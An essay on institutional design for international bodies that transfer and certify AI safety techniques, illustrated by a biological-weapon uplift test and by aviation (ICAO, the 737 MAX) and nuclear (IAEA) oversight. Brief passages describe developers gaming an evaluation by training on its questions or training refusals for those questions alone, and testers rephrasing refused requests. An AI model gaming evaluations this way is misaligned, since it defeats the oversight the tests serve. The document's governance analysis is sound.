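# Institutional design for international bodies that share AI safety techniques

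## What an international AI safety body would share, and how it could be built

An international AI safety body is an organisation through which states, or states and companies, share methods for making artificial intelligence safer and check that recipients use them. These methods mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States set up shared technical bodies long before AI existed. Thompson and Snidal (2011), in *International organization*, describe how states founded the International Telegraphic Union in 1865 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in 1875 to deal with technical matters and set standards.

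An international AI safety body would have two jobs, transfer and certification. Transfer means passing on a safety technique so that the recipient can use it correctly. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised party that a product, organisation or state meets a stated requirement. A safety technique is any method that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm or shows how dangerous the system is. Examples include evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do), training methods that bring a model's behaviour closer to what its developers intend, and standards for containing a model during testing.

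Nobody has settled what form the body should take. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collected forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions. It left open whether an institution should be centralised, whether an informal club would be enough at first, and whether members should decide by consensus or simple majority. It also warned that states now tend to extend existing institutions to new problems rather than create new institutions.

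### Why share with a rival, and why not

A state has a selfish reason to want its rivals' AI to be safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the use of AI products and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders, so national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. The paper also calls AI safety a public good, which tends to be underfunded because whoever pays for a new method keeps only part of the benefit. Companies also benefit when their competitors' AI is safe, because a disaster at one developer would probably bring new rules and public anger down on all of them, and a company that already tests carefully is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors do too.

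The owner of a safety technique can roughly calculate whether sharing it with a rival pays. Let *d* be the amount by which the technique lowers the rival's yearly chance of a serious accident, *h* the harm such an accident would do to the owner, and *c* the yearly cost of sharing. Sharing pays if *d* × *h* is greater than *c*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the technique cuts the rival's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, and an accident would cost the owner $10 billion. Sharing then pays if it costs the owner less than $50 million a year. Most objections to sharing are that *c* is larger than it looks. Another is that *d* is smaller, because a rival with better safety methods may build faster or release models it would otherwise have kept back.

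Secrecy is the most obvious part of *c*. Companies restrict access to their models to stop competitors from imitating them, and states worry that international inspectors would expose their secrets to adversaries. A company that explains how it tests a model may also reveal what the model can do and how its engineers built it.

Capability externality, the extent to which a safety technique also makes AI systems more powerful, is harder to judge. Researchers began training models on human ratings of their answers partly to get models to do what people want, but the same method also produced much better commercial chatbots. A government that gave a rival such a method would strengthen the rival. Ho and colleagues see a similar difficulty with defensive AI systems, because a system good enough to protect against dangerous AI would probably be built from a highly capable general model and would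 be unusually dangerous if misused.

Sharing techniques also takes up researchers' time. Safety researchers are scarce, and an engineer who spends six months teaching a foreign laboratory can't spend that time testing the next model at home. Opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and they could easily attack a minister who helps a rival country's laboratory. States may also stay out of strict agreements because they fear that other members will cheat in secret.

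### A worked example: the biological-weapon test

The strength of these objections depends on the technique. One technique is a test of whether a model helps a user build a biological weapon. In the cheaper version, testers ask the model about the steps where an untrained person would probably get stuck, and biologists grade the answers. The more expensive version uses two groups of volunteers, one given the model and the other only internet search. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to build a weapon. The model's uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 30 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twelve points either way, so the testers could not rule out that the model made no difference.

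The protocol, or written procedure for the test, can go on a public website. It covers how many volunteers take part, how to score half-right answers, what score counts as dangerous, and whether to switch off the model's safeguards.

The questions have to stay secret, partly because a good set amounts to a list of the hard steps in making a weapon, with the answers attached. The score would also become meaningless if a developer got the questions and they ended up in the model's training data, or if the developer trained the model to refuse only those questions.

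Running the test well takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together because written instructions don't capture it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of safety assistance between nuclear rivals around this kind of knowledge. An experienced tester can tell whether a model doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it, knows how to rephrase a refused request, and spots the small mistake that would make a fluent answer useless. Some of this skill also has a capability externality, since the techniques that get the most out of a model in a test also make it more capable in practical use.

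Transferring the test to a laboratory in a rival state would therefore take much more than sending the protocol. The recipient also needs questions, and each way of supplying them has a drawback. The owner can hand over its own set under security rules, but a rival government then holds it. A neutral custodian can keep one set and run it on request, but the recipient learns less because it never sees the questions. The recipient's own biologists can write a new set to the published protocol, but then nobody knows whether a score of 40 on one set means the same as a score of 40 on the other. The tacit knowledge can only be passed on in person. Testers from both laboratories would have to work on the same model for weeks, preferably one that neither side minds exposing.

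The developer would not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ho and colleagues think researchers can develop evaluations, and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), through the kind of interface that outside customers use. But testing a model with its safeguards off usually requires the developer's help.

A certificate could confirm that testers found a model's uplift to be below a set threshold, or that a developer runs the test on every new model before release. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to test or certify. An accreditor could check laboratories' competence by giving several of them a model whose score it already knows and seeing which ones reproduce the score. States that trust one another's accreditation can agree on mutual recognition, by which one state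 accepts another's certificates without repeating the tests. For the biological-weapon test, the United States would have to accept a score from a Chinese laboratory, or the reverse, and neither country is likely to do so without having watched the laboratory at work.

Even a good certificate would be weaker for an AI model than for a boiler or a bridge. Developers update their models often, and a certificate covers only the version tested. A low score may mean the model is harmless or the testers did not try hard enough, so the certificate would have to record how hard they tried.

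### Why use a formal organisation at all

Two governments could do most of this between themselves, but it would be difficult for ten. If ten states each have a national AI institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), they would need forty-five agreements to link every pair, but only ten to join a common body.

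Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, assume that states use such organisations to achieve their own ends, and identify centralisation and independence as the properties that make the organisations useful. For the biological-weapon test, centralisation would mean one bank of questions, one grading scheme and one accreditor. They define independence as "the ability to act with a degree of autonomy" (quoted in Gehring, 2023, *International Organizations as Group Actors*). The test would need independence because neither of two rivals would trust a score that the other's officials could edit. But on their account, states grant independence because they gain from it, and they keep some control over the organisation throughout.

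Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states use informal bodies such as the G7 and G20 instead of formal organisations when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Speed and flexibility are useful for AI, where a testing method can go out of date within months. But weak enforcement is a problem for certification, because a certificate means little if its holder can ignore the requirement behind it. An informal body may therefore be enough for transfer but not for certification. Formal status does not guarantee that a body will last. By Thompson and Snidal's account, more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992.

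### What "hierarchical" and "independent" mean

Designing the body starts with three questions that can be answered separately: who can overrule it, whom it can bind, and who funds and staffs it. These are usually combined into a single choice between a hierarchical body and an independent one. A political organ above a hierarchical body can direct or overrule it, and the body's decisions bind those below it. An independent body sets its own agenda, chooses its own staff and publishes its findings without the approval of states or companies.

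Suppose the body tests a new model and finds uplift above the threshold. Its rules might let a council of member states suppress the finding, and they might require the developer to withhold the model. A body could have both rules, either one, or neither. Funding and staffing can also influence the body, but less visibly. Even if no council can suppress the finding, the body may depend on one government for a third of its budget, or borrow its testers from national institutes that they will return to and hope to be promoted in.

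A body can be both independent and authoritative, as the International Court of Justice most clearly shows. Its judgments bind the states that are parties to a dispute, and no government can overturn them. States accept this because the Court can hear a case only where they have consented to its jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges, and the UN pays them, but these political organs do not control the Court's judgments. The Security Council can also bind states, but it is not independent, because government representatives fill every seat. A panel of academics who can publish whatever they like but have no power over anyone is independent but has no authority.

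In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) devised a way to score such organisations' independence. They took from earlier theory several design features that contribute to a political institution's independence, wrote coding rules for them, and applied the rules to a data set of regional integration arrangements. Gehring counts six indicators in their scheme. Four concern the activities of an organisation's own agents, such as its secretariat. The other two concern the member states' decisions: whether they vote or need unanimity, and whether subsidiary bodies can decide or only the supreme body, where the highest state representatives sit. The voting rule would matter a great deal to the biological-weapon test, because if the council needs unanimity to release a result, the government of the country where the developer is based can block it. The scheme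 measures formal design, and Haftel and Thompson tested it on regional economic blocs, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about safety agencies.

Gehring goes further and argues that an organisation with hardly any staff can become independent of its members through procedure. Expert committees can arrive at beliefs that differ from the combined beliefs of the member governments. Criteria that the members fixed in advance can settle later cases that they would rather bargain over. He cites the executive committees of international funds as an example of decision-making that excludes national power and momentary preferences. This may be the most practical kind of independence for rival states. If they agree on an uplift threshold before anyone tests a particular model, any later dispute has to be about a measurement, and it is harder for them to argue over whose company built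 the model.

### Experts who decide and experts who advise

The second choice is whether the technical arm, meaning the body's scientists, engineers or inspectors, governs or advises. A governing arm makes decisions that take effect without a further political vote, while an advisory arm produces findings that take effect only if a political organ or a state adopts them. This choice is separate from how independent the body as a whole is. An independent agency may limit its scientists to giving advice, and a body under close political control may let its inspectors decide whether a laboratory passes or fails.

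In many intermediate arrangements, experts draft proposals and states vote on them. The experts' influence then depends largely on the voting rule. In a body of thirty states, for example, eleven could block their experts' proposal to lower the threshold for the biological-weapon test if it needed a two-thirds majority to pass. If the proposal instead took effect unless a two-thirds majority rejected it, eleven states could prevent the rejection, so the experts' proposals would usually take effect.

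The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses another compromise. According to Ho and colleagues, scientists and state representatives approve key documents together, line by line, and every amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Governments can therefore soften a sentence but cannot add a finding that the scientists did not make.

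The case for letting experts govern rests mostly on speed and insulation from politics. International standard-setting is slow and AI moves quickly, so if a council of states had to approve each new test, the test would be out of date by the time it was approved. Faith in technical professionals has a long history in this field. David Mitrany's functionalist theory, set out in 1943, held that technical cooperation would need international organisations, and that their professionals would play a central part in getting states to cooperate. Thompson and Snidal judge that the school of thought it inspired ultimately had limited impact.

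One argument against letting experts govern is that setting a threshold is only partly a technical matter. Biologists can estimate how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, but they have no special standing to decide how much of that help a society should tolerate in exchange for a model that also speeds up vaccine research. That is a political question. States are also more likely to let inspectors in, and to stay members, if the inspectors cannot bind them. Non-binding advice can still influence governments. Barnett and Finnemore, whom Gehring quotes, name control over technical expertise and information as one of two sources of an international organisation's power. If only one laboratory in the world can run the biological-weapon test properly, governments will find its advice hard to ignore.

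### Four models, and what to ask of any body

Ho and colleagues outline four institutions that could take on parts of this work. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that develops or acquires advanced AI and gives underserved societies access to it. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models for safety research.

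Transfer and certification would fall mainly to the Governance Organization. It would help put standards into practice, which is the closest any of the four bodies comes to transfer, and Ho and colleagues treat issuing certificates as part of monitoring. The Safety Project would publicise its safety findings, but for the biological-weapon test it would share little beyond the protocol. When Ho and colleagues surveyed existing efforts in 2023, they found early work on standards but "little in the way of implementation support, oversight or certification".

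Aviation, nuclear power and other fields have older bodies that do some of these things. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, calls such analogies a useful start and warns that AI will be unlike the technologies behind them. Putting the same questions to each body is some protection against picking only the flattering resemblances. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) did this for international institutions in general, with five dimensions: membership, scope, centralisation, control and flexibility. Hooghe (2017) likewise scores international organisations on a single set of indicators, accepts that each is in some respects unique, and asks whether the scores make sense on the ground. For bodies that share or certify safety methods, the questions can be narrower:

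- Who decides? The answer should cover who can overrule the technical staff, whom their decisions bind, and what majority states need to adopt or reject a proposal.
- Who pays, and who supplies the staff?
- What does the body transfer? It may be a document, secret material, or skilled people who work alongside the recipient.
- Who certifies, and does the certificate cover a product, an operator, a laboratory or a state? If the certifier needs accreditation, someone has to grant that as well.
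- What happens on failure? A model may fail its test, a member may break the rules, or the certifier may turn out to have been wrong. The body might withdraw a certificate, publish the fact, refer it to a political organ, or have no power to do anything.

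## Civil aviation: common standards, national certificates and international audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. It sets safety standards for international flights and audits the governments that apply them. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft, airlines and pilots, and other states accept their certificates. Under a similar design for AI, each national AI institute would test the models built in its own country, and an international body would audit the institutes.

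ICAO began its audits in 1999, after accidents had risen through the late 1980s and 1990s. Siegele's description of ICAO as mainly a standards-setter, in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, leaves them out. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on ICAO and similar bodies, suggests asking which functions AI needs instead of which institution to copy. Aviation is a good place to try this because separate organisations perform the functions. ICAO writes the standards, national authorities issue the certificates, and much of the punishment for poor oversight comes from the United States.

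### How ICAO makes a standard

Governments signed ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944, and ICAO reprints it in *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). Article 1 recognises each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, so every government could in principle insist on its own tests for every foreign aircraft. To avoid this, members undertake in Article 37 to make their rules as uniform as practicable. ICAO supplies the common text in more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, nearly all of them in 19 annexes to the Convention. States must meet a standard or declare that they do not, whereas a recommended practice is only advice.

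A panel of specialists drafts each new standard. These specialists generally come from governments and industry, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which has nineteen members with experience in aeronautics. According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, the Commission reviews the draft, then sends it to states and industry for comment, revises it and makes a final recommendation to the Council. The process typically takes about two years, which would be too slow for most tests of frontier models.

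The full membership elects 36 states to the Council. The Council adopts the standards under Article 54(l), and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote, or 24 states. The new text then goes to all members and takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority register disapproval. Silence counts as consent, so 97 of the 193 members would have to object in time to block it.

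A state can still opt out of a standard under Article 38 if it finds compliance impracticable, but it must notify ICAO of how its practice differs. When an existing standard is amended, the state has sixty days to do this. The Council then informs the other members. The rule keeps countries with very different resources in one system, but it relies on them to report their own shortcomings. They have some reason not to, because a declared difference may give other governments grounds to refuse their certificates.

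The Commission is a technical advisory body. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a page from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, says the Commission works under the Council's authority and is responsible for 17 of the 19 annexes. Governments nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but ICAO expects them to act independently and not to represent any state or region. Their advice probably carries more weight than their formal position suggests, because they control the wording that reaches the Council and have already dealt with comments from states and industry by the time the Council votes.

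### One aircraft's certificate, from Seattle to Nairobi

When Boeing builds a 737 MAX near Seattle for Ethiopian Airlines and the airline flies it to Nairobi, three governments oversee the aircraft.

Boeing first submits analyses and test results to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to show that the design meets US airworthiness rules. The FAA then issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. The FAA also approves the factory's production system. When Boeing finishes this aircraft, an FAA inspector, or someone the FAA has delegated the task to, checks that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The aircraft leaves with an export certificate of airworthiness, which confirms its condition but doesn't authorise it to carry passengers.

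Ethiopia's civil aviation authority then registers the aircraft. It must satisfy itself about the design, which a small authority normally does by accepting the FAA's type certificate. It issues its own certificate of airworthiness under Article 31, which the aircraft must carry on international flights under Article 29.

In Nairobi, Article 16 allows Kenyan inspectors to board an Ethiopian aircraft and examine its certificate. They don't test the aircraft again, because Article 33 obliges Kenya to recognise Ethiopia's certificate if the requirements behind it meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Governments recognise one another's computer security certificates on a similar basis.

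If the FAA discovers a fault in the design after delivery, it orders a correction and informs the other authorities. Ethiopia then decides what its airline must do.

Only the FAA examined the design in depth. Ethiopia checked one aircraft and its papers, and Kenya checked at most a document. Relying on the FAA's review saves a lot of work and gives countries with few engineers access to modern aircraft. But if the FAA overlooks something in the design, nobody later in the process is likely to catch it.

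### Auditing the regulators

Recognition under Article 33 depends on each state applying the minimum standards, and ICAO checks this through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The auditors examine the government's aviation authority. They don't inspect airlines or re-examine aircraft designs.

The auditors' main tool is a list of standard questions. The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790, covering eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and airports. Each question also belongs to one of eight elements that a working oversight system needs, from an aviation law to a procedure for making airlines fix known problems. If a state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory".

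The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country because it designs and builds no aircraft. If it satisfies the auditors on 480 of the remaining 700, its score is 68.6%. Each question counts equally, so a missing procedure for keeping training records can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a separate score for the questions most directly related to safe operations.

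The latest global average is 69%, for 2025, which ICAO published in July 2026. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* put it at 68.67% at the end of 2024, compared with 62.47% ten years earlier, in a comparison of 159 states. Progress was uneven:

| Element of the oversight system | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
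| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| An authority with staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving known safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores for the first five elements, which cover laws, staff and equipment, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for the last three, which cover how the authority uses those resources, rose by less than four. In West and Central Africa, the score for aviation law went from about 68% to 83%, but the score for resolving safety problems only reached 36%. A government can copy a law from a model text in a few months, but getting an inspector to ground the national airline's aircraft is much harder. An AI body that scored countries on their legislation would probably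 see the same pattern.

The public can look up each state's score by technical area in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare it with the global average. The detailed material is in an online system open only to member states and other authorised users. ICAO also publishes a warning when a state fails to resolve a "significant safety concern", meaning a fault in its oversight that puts international flights at immediate risk. Some governments disclose more themselves. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *The 2023 ICAO focused safety audit and assessment* describes where the auditors wanted closer alignment with ICAO's standards, and it promises corrective plans.

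Many of the published scores are old. The programme's newsletter, ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), reports 20 audits and other activities in 2025, and seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. It has never audited six members, including Somalia and Yemen. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the audit programme in 2026, wants to explore a time limit on old results, but ICAO has not decided on one. The programme also depends on auditors lent by national authorities, so the people who examine one regulator often work for another.

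### Whether better scores mean fewer deaths

Two studies support the usefulness of the audits by linking states' compliance with ICAO's standards to their fatality rates. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found this relationship using a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that are mostly zero or small but occasionally very large, as deaths in air crashes are. It also found that fatality rates varied with a country's GDP and population. An earlier thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013), found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

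This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that audits prevent crashes. A well-run government is likely to satisfy auditors and also to have good airports, well-trained pilots and honest inspectors, and it would have most of these even without ICAO's audits. A stronger test would check whether accidents in the same countries fell after their scores rose.

ICAO has compared accidents worldwide before and after the audits began. It took the lowest fatal accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999, applied it to each year's traffic, and compared the projected accidents with the actual ones up to 2024. Actual accidents fell well below the projection after the audits began. But there is no comparison group, and aircraft technology improved over the same period. ICAO credits the audits only in combination with other causes, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

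Crashes are now so rare that they are weak evidence about any one regulator. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents among large scheduled aircraft worldwide, down from ten in 2024, so nearly every state had none, whatever its audit score. Total deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. AeroSafety World, the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that deficient government oversight had contributed to 33% of commercial accidents over a five-year period in the 2010s. That figure depends on investigators' judgement about causes, but it suggests that the audits target an important problem.

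### Help for states that score badly

A state with findings against it draws up a corrective action plan and uploads evidence as it completes each step. ICAO can verify changes to laws and written procedures from its headquarters. It verifies changes in practice by sending a team to the country on a "coordinated validation mission".

Nigeria raised its score from 70.12% in its 2023 audit to 91.45% after a validation mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, an article from a trade news site. A validation mission checks whether a state has fixed earlier findings but does not search the whole system again for new ones, so the second score is not equivalent to the result of a fresh audit.

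Full audits show less favourable results. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO takes the average net gain of 4.94 points as evidence of a tendency to improve, which is fair on average, but scores fell in 44% of cases. A regulator's performance can decline quickly if a few experienced inspectors leave for better-paid jobs at airlines.

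Small states can rarely afford a full set of specialists, so some share them. Regional safety oversight organisations, such as the Pacific Aviation Safety Office and the East African Community's agency, CASSOA, carry out oversight tasks for several governments. ICAO now assesses these organisations too, at their own request and expense, so that governments can judge which tasks to hand over. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under the revised scheme, which covered CASSOA. For many countries, a regional institute might be the only realistic way to have competent AI testers.

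These measures close gaps slowly. In 2025 the audit programme identified 2,862 findings and closed 985. ICAO can quickly send a state the standard and the audit questions, but training a competent inspector takes years.

### The American ratings

ICAO can publish a bad score, but it can't stop a country's airlines from flying. The United States can keep them from expanding in the American market, which they want to serve. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began to develop its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities, and it formally established the programme in 1992. The assessors judge the authority rather than its individual airlines, using ICAO's standards rather than American ones.

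A foreign airline that wants to fly to the United States needs authority from the US Department of Transportation. Before granting it, the department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can certify and oversee international carriers. The FAA originally used three ratings but merged the bottom two in 2000, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). A regulator is now rated Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not.

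When the FAA moved Malaysia to Category 2 in 2019, Malaysian airlines could keep their existing US services but could not start new ones. India received the same rating on 31 January 2014, after years of consultations with the FAA, according to Huttler, Mullick and colleagues, writing for the law firm Pillsbury. It regained Category 1 in April 2015. The loss of new routes seems to have motivated India more than the consultations had, though one case can't prove this.

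The published ratings also tell American travellers which countries comply, according to *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, the law firm Cozen O'Connor's summary of changes made in 2022. The European Union keeps its own list of unsafe airlines that it bans from its airspace, which sometimes includes every airline from a country.

This division of labour lets ICAO stay on good terms with all its members, because it never has to impose the penalty itself. A similar arrangement is attractive for AI. An international body could write the standards and audit national institutes, and states with large markets could restrict products from jurisdictions that fail. One proposal for certifying jurisdictions, modelled partly on ICAO, relies on such market restrictions.

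The FAA's rating system has two weaknesses. A state whose airlines have no business in the United States has little to lose from a downgrade, and in 2013 the FAA dropped inactive countries from its list. One government also controls the penalties, and other states may doubt its motives. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reported that when the FAA downgraded Russia in 2022, it gave no specific reason beyond non-compliance with ICAO's standards. The finding may have been technically sound, but it came during a wider break in relations after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and outsiders could not easily check it. ICAO audits the United States like any other member, but no foreign government has comparable power over the FAA.

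### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modification of a design it first approved in the 1960s. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and the original version could act on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which also crashed, killing 157.

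Both aircraft had valid certificates. The authorities in Indonesia and Ethiopia had relied on the FAA's approval of the design, as the system expects, and the FAA had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents, and that the FAA did not know enough about it. An ICAO audit would have been very unlikely to find this, because the auditors check whether a state has a sound process for certifying aircraft, and on paper the United States had one of the best in the world.

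After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only in December 2019. So both the original certificate and the later sharing of information were weak. States that had relied on the FAA's judgement of the design also needed to know what it had learned since.

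Other governments stopped deferring to the FAA after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day, 11 March 2019, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. The FAA, by then an outlier, grounded it on 13 March. ICAO played no part in these decisions because it has no power to ground an aircraft. Each state acted through its control over its own airlines and airspace.

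The return to service was slower and much less uniform than the original approval. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. EASA independently reviewed the flight controls and ran its own test flights before approving the aircraft in January 2021, with some conditions that differed from the FAA's. Canada also set extra requirements. EASA announced that it would be more closely involved in later American projects and would assess critical systems itself. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

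Ethiopia could not have repeated the FAA's review of an airliner, and most countries couldn't today, so it would be impractical for states never to rely on one another's certificates. EASA takes a more practical approach, in which a second authority with enough engineers examines the features that are new or could cause a disaster and accepts the first authority's work on the rest. For a frontier AI model, a second institute might rerun the biological-weapon test and a few others of similar importance, and accept the first institute's results for the remaining tests.

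Independent checks also let each government delay a rival's product. China cleared the 737 MAX in December 2021, more than a year after the FAA did, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. Chinese regulators had raised technical concerns of their own, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders could not reliably tell how much each contributed to the delay.

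## Nuclear power: binding inspections and advisory safety standards in one agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs its safeguards inspections and its safety work under different rules. Safeguards inspectors check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, and most states are legally required to admit them. The agency also writes standards for preventing accidents, but it reviews how well a state applies them only when that state invites it. It has no safety equivalent of ICAO's audits, which apply to every member's aviation authority.

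Governments therefore accepted intrusive inspections to guard against weapons programs but refused to let the same agency impose them to prevent accidents. An AI safety body would need to understand why, because its certificates would depend on access to laboratories that states and companies prefer to keep closed.

### The Board and the staff

All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. The 35-seat Board of Governors holds most of the power. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, lists 13 seats for states chosen for their nuclear capability and 22 for states that the Conference elects to two-year terms. The outgoing Board fills the 13 seats, so the leading nuclear countries never have to stand for election. No state has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds.

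The IAEA's Statute puts the Director General under the Board's authority and control. It also forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. These rules give the staff some protection from individual governments, but the agency's dependence on their money weakens it. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter in Microsoft's collection of case studies, notes that the United States provides up to a quarter of the regular budget, which has not grown in real terms since 1985.

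### How inspectors check nuclear material

A state under safeguards declares what nuclear material it has, how much, and where. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktake:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should end the year with 105 kg, so if it holds 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The agency compares this gap with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). A gap of 0.4 kg is probably measurement error. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras, laboratory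 samples and satellite images.

Safeguards were voluntary at first but became compulsory for most states under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) still offer facilities for inspection voluntarily.

In 1991 the agency learned that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors concentrated on the material Iraq declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol. The IAEA also reported that its inspectors carried out more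 than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

The protocol affects what the agency can conclude. An IAEA statement reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025) gives the results for 2024. For 61 states, the agency could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still looking into whether they had undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for another 31 states, which had no protocol. It could conclude nothing about three NPT members that lacked the safeguards agreement the treaty requires. A certificate for an AI developer would likewise need to show whether it covers only the models testers saw, since the developer may have others they know nothing about.

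### What happened when Iran stopped cooperating

Under the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also stop the agency's assistance and ask for materials back. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on the state or authorise force.

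On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States later joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since the attacks.

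Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report a breach, but it delayed reporting Iran. In June 2026, a year after its finding, it said only that it was ready to decide the report's timing and content (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Security Council unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the report, can veto it. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

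The inspectors established what they could no longer verify and told the Board, but they could not get back into the bombed sites. Iran says that safe access is physically impossible after the attacks, and its president has said that Iran will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Even the strongest inspection system among the bodies considered so far depends on the host state to grant access and on the great powers to punish it for refusing.

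### How the agency makes a safety standard

The IAEA publishes safety standards at three levels. A short set of fundamentals sets out the principles, requirements set out what states and operators must do to meet them, and guides recommend how to do it.

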